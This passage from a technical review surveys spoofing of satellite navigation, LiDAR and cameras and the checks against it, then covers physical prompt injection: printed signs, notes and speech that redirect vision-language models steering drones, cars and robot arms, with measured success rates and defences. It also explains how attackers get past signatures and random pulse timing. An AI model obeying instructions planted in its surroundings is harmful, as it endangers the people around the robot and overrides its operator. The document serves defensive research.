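4. If this label does not match the detected object, the software flags the object as a possible forgery.

The tests of 3D-TC2 used two object detectors and 362 recorded scenes, each with a forged object inserted close in front of the car. 3D-TC2 flagged more than 98% of the forged cars that the detectors accepted. Depending on the detector, it flagged 57% or 47% of the forged pedestrians and 95% or 46% of the forged cyclists.

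Even the 95% is less impressive than it looks, because the check would probably flag most real cyclists too. In ordinary scenes, only 1% to 3% of the cells inside the boxes around nearby cyclists had the right label on the predicted map. The prediction network had seen few cyclists in training and classified only about 19% of them correctly.

ADoPT, the method by Cho and colleagues, uses no boxes or labels. It estimates how each point in the earlier scans has moved, shifts the points to where they should now be, and adds them to the current scan. It then groups nearby points into clusters and removes any cluster that contains points from earlier scans. If a sizeable cluster of new points remains, it raises an alarm.

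ADoPT detected 97% of scans with forged cars, 98% of those with forged cyclists and 95% of those with forged pedestrians. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of normal scans, compared with about 20% for 3D-TC2 in the same tests. It detected 85% of forged cars made of very few points, with a false alarm rate of 9.3%.

These figures are not good enough for use in a car. At ten scans per second, a false alarm rate of 4.5% means 27 false alarms a minute. The software also took 2.1 seconds to process a scan, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 29 metres. A faster version took 0.7 seconds but kept only about 87% of the accuracy. Cho and colleagues also chose different settings for dense and sparse forgeries, but a car would not know which kind to expect.

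A more basic weakness in the tests of both methods is that each forged object appeared in only one scan, whereas a real attack usually has to last for several. From the second scan onwards, the forged object has a history too. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting forged points as soon as the software detects them, so that those in the next scan again have nothing earlier to match. They did not test this, and a mistake could be dangerous. If the software wrongly deleted a real pedestrian who had stepped out from behind a van, the pedestrian would have no history in the next scan either.

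Neither study tested an adaptive attacker. The study by You and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, but the attacks it tested did not use that knowledge. An obvious adaptation would be to make the forged object first appear far away and then approach at a plausible speed.

### Whether an object moves as its kind moves

If a model labels an object a pedestrian but the object moves at 60 km/h, the label is probably wrong. PercepGuard, a 2023 detector, tracks an object's bounding box from frame to frame and uses a neural network to check whether the object's movement fits its label. It is meant for attacks that change a label, such as making the model classify a car as a person.

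Xu, Deng and Zhang, in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, avoid neural networks in the check itself. They extended PhyScout, their 2024 detector for self-driving cars, to other robots. The software finds distinctive points in a camera image, such as corners and edges, and uses the robot's estimated motion to predict where they should appear in the next image. The average distance between the predicted and actual points shows whether the estimate fits what the camera sees:

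- If the distance is large, the robot has probably misjudged its own motion.
- If the distance is small but the reported position jumps, the position is probably false.
- If the points on an object are where they should be but the object detector no longer reports it, something may be hiding the object from the detector.
- If the points match but the object's label changes, the model has probably misclassified it.

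In a driving simulator, this method detected 99.5% of attacks, each within a tenth of a second. But the attacks were easy to detect. The researchers changed data inside the driving software, which an environment attacker cannot do, and their position attack was a sudden jump that a simple speed limit would also have caught. In fog, neither this method nor PercepGuard detected any attacks. On motorways, the method raised false alarms because fewer points stayed in view long enough to match. Xu, Deng and Zhang argue that detectors built on neural networks, such as PercepGuard, are vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but they did not test an adaptive attack on either method.

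None of these checks can reliably expose a stationary misleading sign. A stop sign with stickers was already there in the previous frame, and as the car approaches, it moves across the image as a fixed object should. This movement is also consistent with a false label of "speed limit", because both kinds of sign stand still. If the model misreads the sign in every frame, the frames all agree. You et al. acknowledge the same limit for 3D-TC2, which would not detect a specially shaped object lying on the road as the car approaches.

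The check can still detect such an attack if the misreading is not steady. In a real-world test by Xu, Deng and Zhang, the model recognised a stop sign with an adversarial patch for the first 50 frames, then labelled it a sports ball. The check detected the change of label. It would have missed the error if the model had labelled the sign a sports ball from the start, just as a parked receiver first switched on during a spoofing attack has no earlier position to compare with the false one.

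## Direction checks, random challenges and signed signals

A receiver can check which directions its signals come from, even if it has no record of an earlier position. True signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends everything from one antenna. An attacker needs transmitters in several places to fake the directions too. It is also hard to forge a signed signal, which takes a key that the satellite operator has not yet published, or to pass a random challenge, which requires knowing when a sensor will send its next pulse.

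### Measuring direction with two antennas

The carrier wave of the main civil GPS signal is about 19 centimetres long. Suppose two antennas are a distance $d$ apart, and a signal arrives at an angle $\theta$ from the direction straight in front of the pair. It travels $d\sin\theta$ farther to one antenna than to the other, so its phase at the two antennas differs by

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{d\,\sin\theta}{\lambda}$$

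cycles, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. According to Psiaki and Humphreys, a well-designed receiver measures phase to about a fortieth of a cycle, or 5 millimetres of the wave. With antennas 10 centimetres apart, an error of that size shifts the measured angle by about 3 degrees. The accuracy is worse for signals that arrive nearly along the line joining the antennas, because $\sin\theta$ hardly changes there.

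The table gives the phase differences, in cycles, for four satellites and for a spoofer that imitates them.

| | Satellite 1 | Satellite 2 | Satellite 3 | Satellite 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True signals, from −60°, −20°, 10° and 45° | −0.46 | −0.18 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| False signals, all from 30° | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

If four signals show the same phase difference between two antennas, that suggests they come from a single transmitter, wherever it is. The receiver doesn't need to know which way it is facing. A system using this check detected spoofing in real time aboard a cruising yacht.

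Two antennas measure only one component of the direction, and a full measurement takes at least three. A single antenna is enough if it moves in a known way. On an aircraft, wind and steering cause small movements that an inertial unit can sense and a spoofer can hardly predict. These movements change the phase of each true signal by an amount that depends on its satellite's position.

*Spoof Detection and Mitigation Technologies* (Lo, 2020) describes a single antenna about three inches across that uses polarisation, the way the wave's electric field turns. Signals from satellites overhead turn mostly to the right. A signal arriving from low down, across the vehicle's skin, contains equal right-turning and left-turning parts, and the phase difference between them reveals its direction.

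### Testing direction and distance together

The most thorough recent version is SCHIEBER, which Elmiger, Marti and Studer (2025) describe in *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing*. It tries to recover the true position as well as raise an alarm. If the receiver finds two signals with the same satellite's code, it initially keeps both and tests all the signals in pairs.

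Two satellites and the receiver form a triangle. The receiver knows the distance $D$ between the satellites from their published orbits, and it measures the angle $\gamma$ between their signals. It also knows the difference $\Delta$ between their pseudoranges, in which its own clock error cancels out. The unknown distance $\rho$ to the first satellite then follows from the law of cosines:

$$D^2 = \Delta^2 + 2\rho(\rho-\Delta)(1-\cos\gamma)$$

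If $\rho$ falls outside 18,000 to 28,000 kilometres, at least one of the two signals is probably false.

Suppose the satellites are 21,000 and 23,000 kilometres away and 60 degrees apart in the sky. Then $D$ is about 22,070 kilometres and $\Delta$ is −2,000 kilometres, and solving the equation gives the correct distance to the first satellite, 21,000 kilometres. Now suppose a spoofer sends both signals from one antenna with the same pseudoranges, and measurement error makes them appear 3 degrees apart. The equation then gives a distance of about 419,000 kilometres, which is farther than the Moon.

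The software searches for the largest group of signals in which every pair passes the test. This removes a weakness of redundancy checks, which can accept seven false signals that agree with one another and reject three true ones. If the seven come from a single antenna, they fail the test when paired with each other, however well their pseudoranges agree.

Elmiger and colleagues simulated a stationary receiver with eight antennas in a ring and ran 200 random trials for each type of attack. When a spoofer imitated four satellites at the strength of the true signals, an ordinary receiver found its position in fewer than 10% of the trials. When the false signals were ten times stronger, it never did. In both cases, SCHIEBER did about as well as without an attack, with errors of about 30 metres or less. It also withstood up to four jamming antennas, the number its filter could suppress, but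 with a fifth it failed about half the time.

These results come only from simulations, which left out reflections of the true signals. The false signals also had randomly chosen distances, so they were not consistent with any single false position. This hardly matters for a single transmitter, since the directions alone reveal it. It matters more for an attacker with several transmitters in plausible directions, which the trials did not include. Elmiger and colleagues acknowledge that a false signal from nearly the right direction, with a slightly wrong pseudorange, can pass the test.

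They also left out attackers who cancel the true signals, because they consider cancellation hardly feasible against a receiver with several antennas. Humphreys's group had studied cancellation experimentally and found that the calibration problems could be overcome, though Psiaki and Humphreys do not say that the experiments included receivers with several antennas.

Size is another obstacle, because eight antennas spaced half a wavelength apart form a ring about 25 centimetres across, which fits on a ship or lorry but not in a phone. Direction checks are weakest when the operator is the attacker. A fishing crew that wants to fool its own tracker can place a small transmitter next to each antenna. Psiaki and Humphreys therefore recommend a sealed, opaque cover that hides where the antennas are.

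Microphones seem the best candidates for a direction check among AI inputs. A voice reaches all the microphones in a smart speaker within a fraction of a millisecond, with delays that depend on where the person is standing. A laser aimed at one microphone produces a false voice signal that the others do not pick up. The check does not help against a command hidden in a song, which reaches every microphone as ordinary sound.

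### Signing the message and publishing the key later

Satellites can also send proof that their data is authentic, a technique called navigation message authentication. The obvious method is a digital signature, which the operator makes with a private key and anyone can check with a public key. These signatures are long and satellites send data slowly, so Psiaki and Humphreys expected a check to take between several seconds and several minutes.

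Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) uses shorter codes, called tags, and publishes the key to each tag only after sending it. The keys form a chain. The operator picks a secret last key $K_n$ and computes the earlier ones with a function $F$ that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse:

$$K_{i-1} = F(K_i)$$

The satellites then use the keys in the opposite order, starting from $K_1$. Leaving out some details, the check works like this:

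1. The operator signs the first key, $K_0$, with a long-term private key. Receivers check this signature once.
2. A satellite sends its navigation data, together with a tag computed from the data and the secret key $K_i$.
3. The receiver stores both. It cannot check the tag yet, and nobody else can forge one.
4. The satellite publishes $K_i$. The receiver applies $F$ and confirms that the result is $K_{i-1}$, which it already trusts.
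5. The receiver computes the tag itself. If the two tags match, the data came from Galileo.

Once a key is public, anybody can make valid tags with it, so the receiver must reject tags that arrive too late. To do that, it needs a rough idea of the time from a source other than the signals it is checking. An ordinary clock is enough. The receiver clock that Baweja examined drifted by 27 nanoseconds a second, and at that rate would take more than eleven years to be ten seconds off.

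The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) dates the start of the operational service to 24 July 2025. Many receivers need only new software to use it. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed an OSNMA-compatible tachograph, the device that records driving hours. This use is demanding because the driver may want to fake the vehicle's position. A project that built OSNMA into tachographs combined it with other anti-spoofing techniques.

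ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that in trials at Jammertest, receivers with OSNMA distinguished Galileo's own messages from maliciously altered ones. OSNMA does not protect against jamming, and RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports a Finnish finding that strong jamming can overcome and degrade it. This is expected, since a receiver can't check tags it can't read. The European Commission's official service definition, *Galileo OSNMA SDD v1.0*, also offers users no guarantee.

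Airliners encounter spoofing every day but do not yet benefit from signed signals. Felux and colleagues report that the major manufacturers fit navigation equipment that relies on GPS alone, and that changing the standards for aviation receivers takes a long time. The operators of Galileo plan to add authentication for GPS navigation data, but an aircraft would still need a receiver that can use it.

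The delay matters even without an attack. OSNMA works in 30-second blocks (Inside GNSS, *OSNMA*), and an airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 7.5 kilometres in that time. A newly started receiver also waits longer for its first authenticated position. Galan, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix*, look for ways to shorten this wait, such as salvaging the readable parts of damaged blocks and combining data that several satellites repeat.

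### A valid signature on a late signal

OSNMA protects the data on a satellite's orbit and clock, but not the signal's travel time, so an attacker can leave the signed data untouched and change only its arrival time.

The simplest way to get past a signature is to rebroadcast the whole signal, which is called meaconing. The attacker can also generate false signals and copy each unpredictable bit into them while that bit is still arriving. Psiaki and Humphreys call this security code estimation and replay. The attacker has to guess at the start of each bit and is wrong about half the time, but corrects a wrong guess once enough of the true bit has arrived.

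Suppose the correction comes a quarter of the way through. A receiver that adds up the whole bit gets $-\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 = \tfrac12$ of the normal total. The sign is still right, so the receiver reads the correct bit and the tag passes verification. To detect the attack, a receiver has to examine the start of each unpredictable bit separately. An attacker can avoid early mistakes by delaying the false signals until they know each bit, but a check on the receiver's clock may then expose the delay.

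Encrypting the ranging code itself makes copying much harder. Military GPS does this, but every receiver must then hold a secret key, which is impractical for billions of civilian users. Galileo's coming Signal Authentication Service (SAS) avoids the problem by combining an encrypted code with OSNMA's delayed keys. Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution*, explain the procedure:

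1. The satellite transmits an encrypted code that outsiders cannot predict.
2. Galileo selects extracts of up to 16 milliseconds from this code, encrypts them again with an OSNMA key that is still secret, and puts them on a public server. The receiver downloads them in advance.
3. When an extract is due, the receiver records the raw radio signal.
4. After the satellites publish the key, the receiver unlocks the extract and correlates it with the recording. A peak shows that the secret code was present, and the location of the peak gives the travel time.

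The answer comes at least ten seconds after the signal, and a new key arrives every 30 seconds. Galan-Figueras and colleagues achieved both figures with real signals near Leuven, Belgium. Only two satellites were regularly transmitting the encrypted code, and they were never both in view, so a full position could not be computed. But the team knew the antenna's position, so the clock was the only unknown and one satellite was enough to solve for it. The keys and orbit data came over the internet, so the test did not cover a receiver that takes everything from the satellites.

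The first full position followed on 16 September 2026. Five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal over Europe for two hours, while receivers at Jammertest in Norway and at a laboratory in the Netherlands computed their positions from it (ESA, *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*, 2026). EUSPA's announcement of the test (2026) calls the result the first civil position authenticated in both its data and its ranging. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* set a target of encrypting the signal on nearly all Galileo satellites within 2026. Validation is due in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

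The planned GPS scheme, Chimera (Chips Message Robust Authentication), is less advanced. Its designers want to authenticate the orbit data and the ranging together, according to *NAVIGATION TECHNOLOGY SATELLITE*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The laboratory chose an experimental satellite, NTS-3, to test it, and L3Harris (2025), which built the satellite, announced its launch in August 2025. No results or measured delays from orbit appear to be public. The older civil GPS signal has too few spare bits for signatures, as Psiaki and Humphreys pointed out, so the signatures would have to go into a newer signal.

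Copying an encrypted code is difficult because its values change millions of times a second and each one is weaker than the surrounding noise. But an attacker who estimates them slightly better than chance can make up for the errors by transmitting at higher power. If the share of correct values is $p$, the copy correlates with the true code at $2p-1$ of full strength. At 60% correct, this is a fifth, so the attacker needs five times the amplitude, or 25 times the power, to match a true signal. A power check then has a good chance of detecting the attack.

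A relay passes on the encrypted code exactly as the satellite sent it, so it doesn't have to estimate anything, and the signature is valid because the message is genuine. Galan-Figueras and colleagues leave advanced meaconing out of scope and suggest looking for unusual power or traces of the true signals. A relay 300 metres away also sets the receiver's clock back by at least a microsecond, which a clock drift check can detect if the receiver had accurate time beforehand. If the attacker delays each signal separately to keep the clock right, the satellites all seem too far away, and the computed position is typically underground.

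### Which combinations cover most attacks

Psiaki and Humphreys based their cost ranking of 13 attacks and 13 defences on equipment, expertise and difficulty of operation. The table lists six of the defences, from the cheapest to the most expensive, and shows how many attacks each has a high chance of detecting. It groups the attacks by how they deal with the unpredictable parts of a signal.

| Defence | Rebroadcast (3 attacks) | Estimate and replay (4) | Other forged signals (6) | All 13 |
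|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power, jumps, distortion and drift | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Signed messages alone | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Signed messages, with checks on the start of each bit, power and drift | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Several receiving antennas | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Fully encrypted code, as in military GPS | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The most expensive defence does not get a high rating against rebroadcasting, even though a simple relay is the cheapest attack in the ranking. Signed messages alone get a low rating against all seven attacks that relay or copy the true signal.

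For receivers in hostile surroundings, Psiaki and Humphreys suggest combining several antennas with signed messages and their supporting checks. At least one of these two defenses rates high against every attack except a relay with several receiving and several transmitting antennas, where the best rating is intermediate. Replacing the extra antennas with monitoring of power, jumps, distortion and drift would be cheaper and, by their own ratings, slightly better. This monitoring tends to miss only the four attacks that cancel the true signals, and signed messages with the supporting checks rate high against all four. Together, the monitoring and the signed messages with their checks rate high against all 13 attacks without a second antenna.

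A "high" rating is not quantified, and costs have changed since 2016, when no civil satellite system offered signed messages as an operational service. Galileo now provides signatures free to any receiver that can read its data.

Adding checks also adds false alarms if any one check can trigger the alarm. Ten independent checks that each give one false alarm a month would together give about one every three days. Lo warns that no single countermeasure is a complete solution, and recommends weighing the results of the checks jointly, so that two mildly suspicious readings can count for more than either alone.

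### Sensors that send their own pulses

LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors transmit signals, unlike a satellite receiver, so they can test for an attacker by changing what they send. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues proposed this in *PyCRA* (2015), using magnetic wheel-speed sensors as one example. The sensor stops transmitting at random moments. Real objects then have nothing to reflect, so any signal that arrives must come from another source. To avoid detection, an attacker has to notice each silence and stop in time, but no equipment reacts instantly. The next year, Shin and colleagues showed in *Sampling Race* that an attacker can still stop in time by using equipment that samples faster than the sensor.

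A LiDAR would need to skip only a few of its pulses to detect forged points. Suppose it skips 1% at random, and an attacker who doesn't know which ones adds a fake car made of 60 points, the number that fooled all three types of detector in the CARLO study. The chance that at least one fake point coincides with a skipped pulse is $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or 45%, in a single scan. After ten scans, about one second of driving, it is 99.8%. A single stray echo could come from another car's LiDAR, so the software would have to detect several before raising an alarm.

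Silences do not expose an attacker who detects each outgoing pulse and replies to it. But the reply is always late. If the attacker is at distance $r$ and takes a time $\delta$ to respond, the false point appears at

$$r + \frac{c\,\delta}{2}$$

which is behind the attacker. A reaction time of 100 nanoseconds puts it 15 metres behind. To place a false car closer than that, the attacker must send the reply before the pulse arrives, which is possible only if the LiDAR fires on a predictable schedule. Random timing removes the schedule. The attacker is then in the position of a GNSS relay, which can make signals late but never early.

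A LiDAR can also send its pulses in a pattern, such as a varying gap between two pulses, and reject echoes that lack the pattern. An attacker who fires without detecting the pulses has to guess the pattern. An attacker who copies each pulse as it arrives reproduces the pattern, but the copies again arrive late.

Some commercial LiDARs now have such features, perhaps mainly to keep them from mistaking one another's pulses for their own. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024), Sato and colleagues tested nine older and newer models. Random timing made it much harder to make a chosen shape, such as a car, appear at a chosen place. But they could still make real objects disappear by firing pulses at a high rate, without trying to match the sensor's timing.

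This works because a LiDAR with a range of 150 metres detects echoes for one microsecond after each pulse, so an attacker who fires once every microsecond gets a pulse into every detection period, whenever it begins. If the sensor keeps only the strongest echo, a stronger false pulse replaces the true one and moves the point to a random distance, so the object appears as scattered points. Randomised timing therefore makes spoofing closer to jamming, which is easier to notice but can still hide a pedestrian.

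Other attacks avoid the challenge. Electromagnetic interference acts on the sensor's electronics, so the attacker sends no light that could have the wrong timing or pattern. A mirror, the optical equivalent of meaconing, returns the LiDAR's own pulses, so it passes any test of this kind, as does the altered traffic cone.

### Signed pictures of a misleading scene

A camera can sign its pictures much as Galileo signs its messages. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It attaches a signed record, called content credentials, to an image, video or sound file. The record can list the device or program that made the file and any later edits. It also contains a hash, a short number computed from the file's contents. If even one pixel changes and the record isn't updated, the file no longer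 matches the hash and the check fails.

A valid signature is evidence that nobody has changed the picture since the camera recorded it. This helps against an intruder who replaces a car's video feed, or somebody who submits an edited photograph as evidence. An environment attacker acts before the camera records the picture, so its signature is still valid. For example, the camera will correctly sign a picture of a stop sign with stickers on it, or of shapes that a projector shines into its lens.

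The same limit applies to OSNMA, but it matters less there. A satellite signs its signal at the source, so only the path to the receiver is unprotected, and the signal's timing gives some information about that path. A camera can sign its data only after the light has arrived. A passive sensor observing uncooperative objects such as pedestrians, kerbs and parked cars has no sender that could sign at the source, because these objects send no messages and hold no keys.

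A few objects could carry signatures. For example, a road authority might print a signed code on every stop sign, which a car could check with a public key. An attacker could photograph the code and print it on a false sign elsewhere, and it would pass the check, just as a rebroadcast satellite signal does. To prevent this, the code would have to identify the junction where the sign belongs, and the car would need a trustworthy position to compare with it. The scheme would also not help a car detect that a sign is missing.

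## Written and spoken instructions placed in the surroundings

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes pictures and text and answers in text. Researchers and companies have begun to use such models to steer robots, drones and experimental cars. The operator describes a task in ordinary words, and the model turns each camera image into a command such as "stop" or "turn left". Because the model can read text in these images, someone who wants to redirect the robot can put up a sign with written instructions.

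This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts an instruction into material that a model is only meant to examine, and the model follows it. The material is often a web page or an email, but here it is a sign, a label or a spoken sentence. If $q$ is the operator's task and $z$ the camera image, the model computes

$$y = f_\theta(q, z)$$

The attacker cannot change $q$ but can change $z$ by altering the surroundings. The sign is a misleading scene, not a false signal, because the camera captures the text correctly. The error occurs when the model treats part of $z$ as part of $q$. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) says the text on such a sign arrives through a data channel instead of an instruction channel. Language models cannot reliably tell the two apart, according to *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026). A satellite receiver avoids this problem because it puts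 the satellites' data into fixed equations that the data cannot change.

### Signs that redirect vehicles and robots

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs on three simulated or recorded tasks: a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a drone looking for a police car, and a car deciding what to do next. They designed the signs on one set of images and tested them on another. They also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car. Another vehicle blocked the robotic car's way, so the right command was to stop. The table shows how often two models gave the answer the attacker wanted, in percent.

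| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Finding a police car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving in traffic | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robotic car, sign at the side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

InternVL, a small open model, often chose wrongly even when no sign was present, so the signs made less difference to it than the last column suggests. In a flight simulator, the drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the unsafe one in 92% of runs with a sign.

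The attacker in these tests knew the model's standing instructions and could try out signs on it beforehand. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, instead assumed an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor how the target system responds. Across ten models, they report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulators and over 80% on a real ground vehicle.

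In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that sorts fruit and vegetables into baskets. They put one of 20 printed notes on the table, photographed the scene from above and asked three models for a plan, which the arm did not carry out. The notes worked 29.4% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27.0% on GPT-4o and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that claimed some authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on how the operator phrased the task. The notes worked more often when the operator spelled out the sorting rule, because this gave them a rule to replace. Gemini then followed 41% of all notes, compared with 21% when the operator only named the basket.

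In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read it and deferred to it. Samarakoon and colleagues think Qwen resisted mainly because it paid little attention to text, which might not help against a more conspicuous note. Their figures only partly support this, because Qwen followed only roughly a fifth of the notes it mentioned, obeying the note in about 90 trials and explicitly rejecting it in about 345. By the same calculation, Gemini followed more than half and GPT-4o about three quarters.

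People who rely on a model's description of their surroundings are also at risk. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, took more than 200 photographs of printed notes through smart glasses and showed them to 12 models. In one task, the wearer faces stairs and asks whether the way ahead is safe. Qwen3-VL-235B gave the attacker's answer every time, and Claude Haiku did so 23% of the time. Over all tasks, Qwen's average rate of giving the attacker's answer fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at two and a half metres.

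There is less evidence on speech. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in which people made a Unitree robot dog attack a person just by talking to it. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a study called RIPA, which injected instructions into an experimental robot system through printed text, speech and LiDAR data.

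Most of the models in these experiments are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer hold, but the problem remains. In November, Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, reported on RoboSpoof, a test of five systems involving GPT-6, Claude and Gemini models. Even the most cautious system did not fully resist the visual tricks. The trick in the headline is a blurred spot on the camera, not a written instruction, so the test is better evidence about misleading images in general than about signs.

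### What the earlier checks can test

A real sign passes nearly every check that works for satellite navigation. It reflects ordinary daylight, so there is no extra power to measure. It blocks laser pulses and casts a shadow like any other board, and it moves across the image as a fixed object should. LiDAR confirms that the board is there, and the camera's digital signature on the image is valid. Someone speaking aloud also passes a test for laser-injected sound, although a robot that can locate its operator could ignore voices from elsewhere.

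Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, tried the nearest equivalents of distortion and motion checks. They placed objects carrying misleading text in virtual rooms and streets and asked models to describe the scene. One check looked for objects that floated or faced an implausible way, and a second tested whether an object changed naturally from frame to frame. If a check flagged an object, the software told the model to ignore the text on it. The attack's success rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 63.1% to 41.6% with the first check and to 50.9% with the second.

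Some of this improvement probably comes from the virtual setting, where software chose the positions and some objects looked out of place. Neither check would detect a real sign hung straight on a real wall. The attack worked on 52% to 56% of images in real surroundings with no defence.

That leaves checks on what the sign says:

- **The assigned task.** A note that sends fruit to the wrong basket contradicts the operator's command.
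- **Maps and other records.** A road authority's list of closures could confirm a diversion sign. But people put up temporary signs precisely because the map is out of date, so a missing entry proves little.
- **Independent evidence about the same fact.** If a sign declares a roof safe to land on and the camera shows people standing there, the sign is wrong.

Contradicting evidence helps only if the software prioritizes it over the text. In the robotic car experiment, GPT-4o wrote that driving on could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to proceed.

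### Keeping instructions apart from data

The simplest defence is a standing instruction to ignore any text in the image. Software can also remove the text before the model receives the image, or a second model call can check the plan. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent.

| Defence | Study | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore text | Samarakoon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 27.0 | 6.7 |
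| Instruction to ignore text | Samarakoon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4 | 0.3 |
| Instruction to ignore text | Li and Chen | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.1 | 48.6 |
| Covering all text | Samarakoon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| Blurring text that a separate model finds suspicious | Li and colleagues, stairs task | Qwen3-VL-235B | 100.0 | 15.3 |
| Same model checks the plan in a new call | Samarakoon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 27.0 | 4.1 |
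| Same model checks the plan in a new call | Samarakoon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4 | 2.9 |

The averages include two notes, out of 20, that GPT-4o followed every time when the operator had spelled out the sorting rule, even with the instruction to ignore text.

Covering all text stops the attack completely, but the robot then can't read a medicine label or a "road closed" sign. Burbano and colleagues make the same objection to text filters in general. They also doubt that authentication would work outside closed settings such as a household, where the system can know whose orders to accept. On a public road, a worker the car has never encountered must be able to stop it with a hand-held sign.

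Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, replace text in an image instead of deleting it. Their software finds the text most likely to affect the model's answer, makes two copies of the image with different irrelevant words replacing that text, and compares the model's answers to the two copies. They report a recovery rate of 68% to 75% and a harm rate of about 1% or less. This consistency check measures how much the answer depends on the text, but it cannot show whether the text was true.

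Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured both sides of the trade-off by testing helpful signs alongside misleading ones. A low attack rate can simply mean that a model ignores signs. GPT-5, for instance, followed none of the misleading text in one test but only 3.7% of the helpful text. A filter that removed every embedded instruction brought both rates to zero. Their own defence calls the same model three times:

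1. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image.
2. The second compares the list with the user's instruction and rules on whether the text is a legitimate constraint or an attempt to take over the task.
3. The third makes a plan that follows either the text or the user, depending on the ruling.

When GPT-4o edited images, the three-step defence reduced its compliance with plain misleading text from 7.8% to 1.1% and raised its compliance with helpful text from 55.9% to 99.0%. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, GPT-4o alone moved a toy despite a note that its paint was wet, but with the defence, it warned the user. In a drone scene, a system using the defence compared a sign marking a roof as safe with the people visible on that roof, and chose another one. The robot and drone results are single cases, and the percentages come from text added to digital images.

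### Whether a second model is independent evidence

Chang and colleagues argue that separating the step that reads the scene from the step that judges it makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to deceive both. Samarakoon and colleagues' results give this some support. Their checker was the same model looking at the same image, yet only about 15% of the attacks that fooled GPT-4o also fooled the checker. If the checker had been fooled independently at GPT-4o's original rate, the figure would have been 27%. The checker probably did better because it was answering a different question, whether the plan followed the operator's command.

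Using a different model might help further. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that vulnerability to text in images varies substantially between models. In the sorting experiment, one note fooled GPT-4o in 86% of trials and Qwen in 2%, so Qwen's answer would often have contradicted GPT-4o's.

The first evidence against relying on a checker is that two of the 20 notes fooled all three models, with average success rates of 80% and 67%. Suppose that five of 20 notes always fool the planner and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 25%. If a checker independently misses a quarter of the attacks, the rate falls to about 6%, but if it misses the same five notes, the rate stays at 25% and an attacker who knows which notes they are succeeds every time.

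The failures that remained after the second check did cluster in this way. On Gemini, they were concentrated in the two notes that claimed to be about safety or calibration. If those two notes caused all the remaining failures, they still worked in about 29% of trials, ten times the average.

Reading the sign a second time can strengthen the attack. When Chang and colleagues used only the step that lists the text, Gemini's compliance with misleading text rose from 5.5% to 36.0% and Claude's from 11.5% to 29.1%. Copying the words out of the picture had added them to the text that the model treats as instructions. Pixel changes computed with complete knowledge of the underlying model still succeeded against the full defence 56% of the time. An attacker who can alter only the surroundings could hardly produce such changes, but the result shows that one weakness in a model's vision can affect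 all three steps.

Detection worked worst when a model was asked to report attacks while doing its normal work. Li and Chen told Gemini 2.0 Flash to output a code word if an image contained instructions and to answer as usual otherwise. The model missed every attack and raised a false alarm on 13.9% of clean images.

It appears that no one published a test of these defences against an adaptive attacker in 2025 or 2026. Samarakoon and colleagues leave such tests to future work, and Li and colleagues call their defences prototypes. Chang and colleagues argue formally that their design demands more effort from attackers, but the attacks they report were not designed to get past it. Attackers who can test signs against a planner could also test them against a planner and checker together. The ten image detectors failed once attackers took them into account, which is a reason to expect the measured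 rates to rise.

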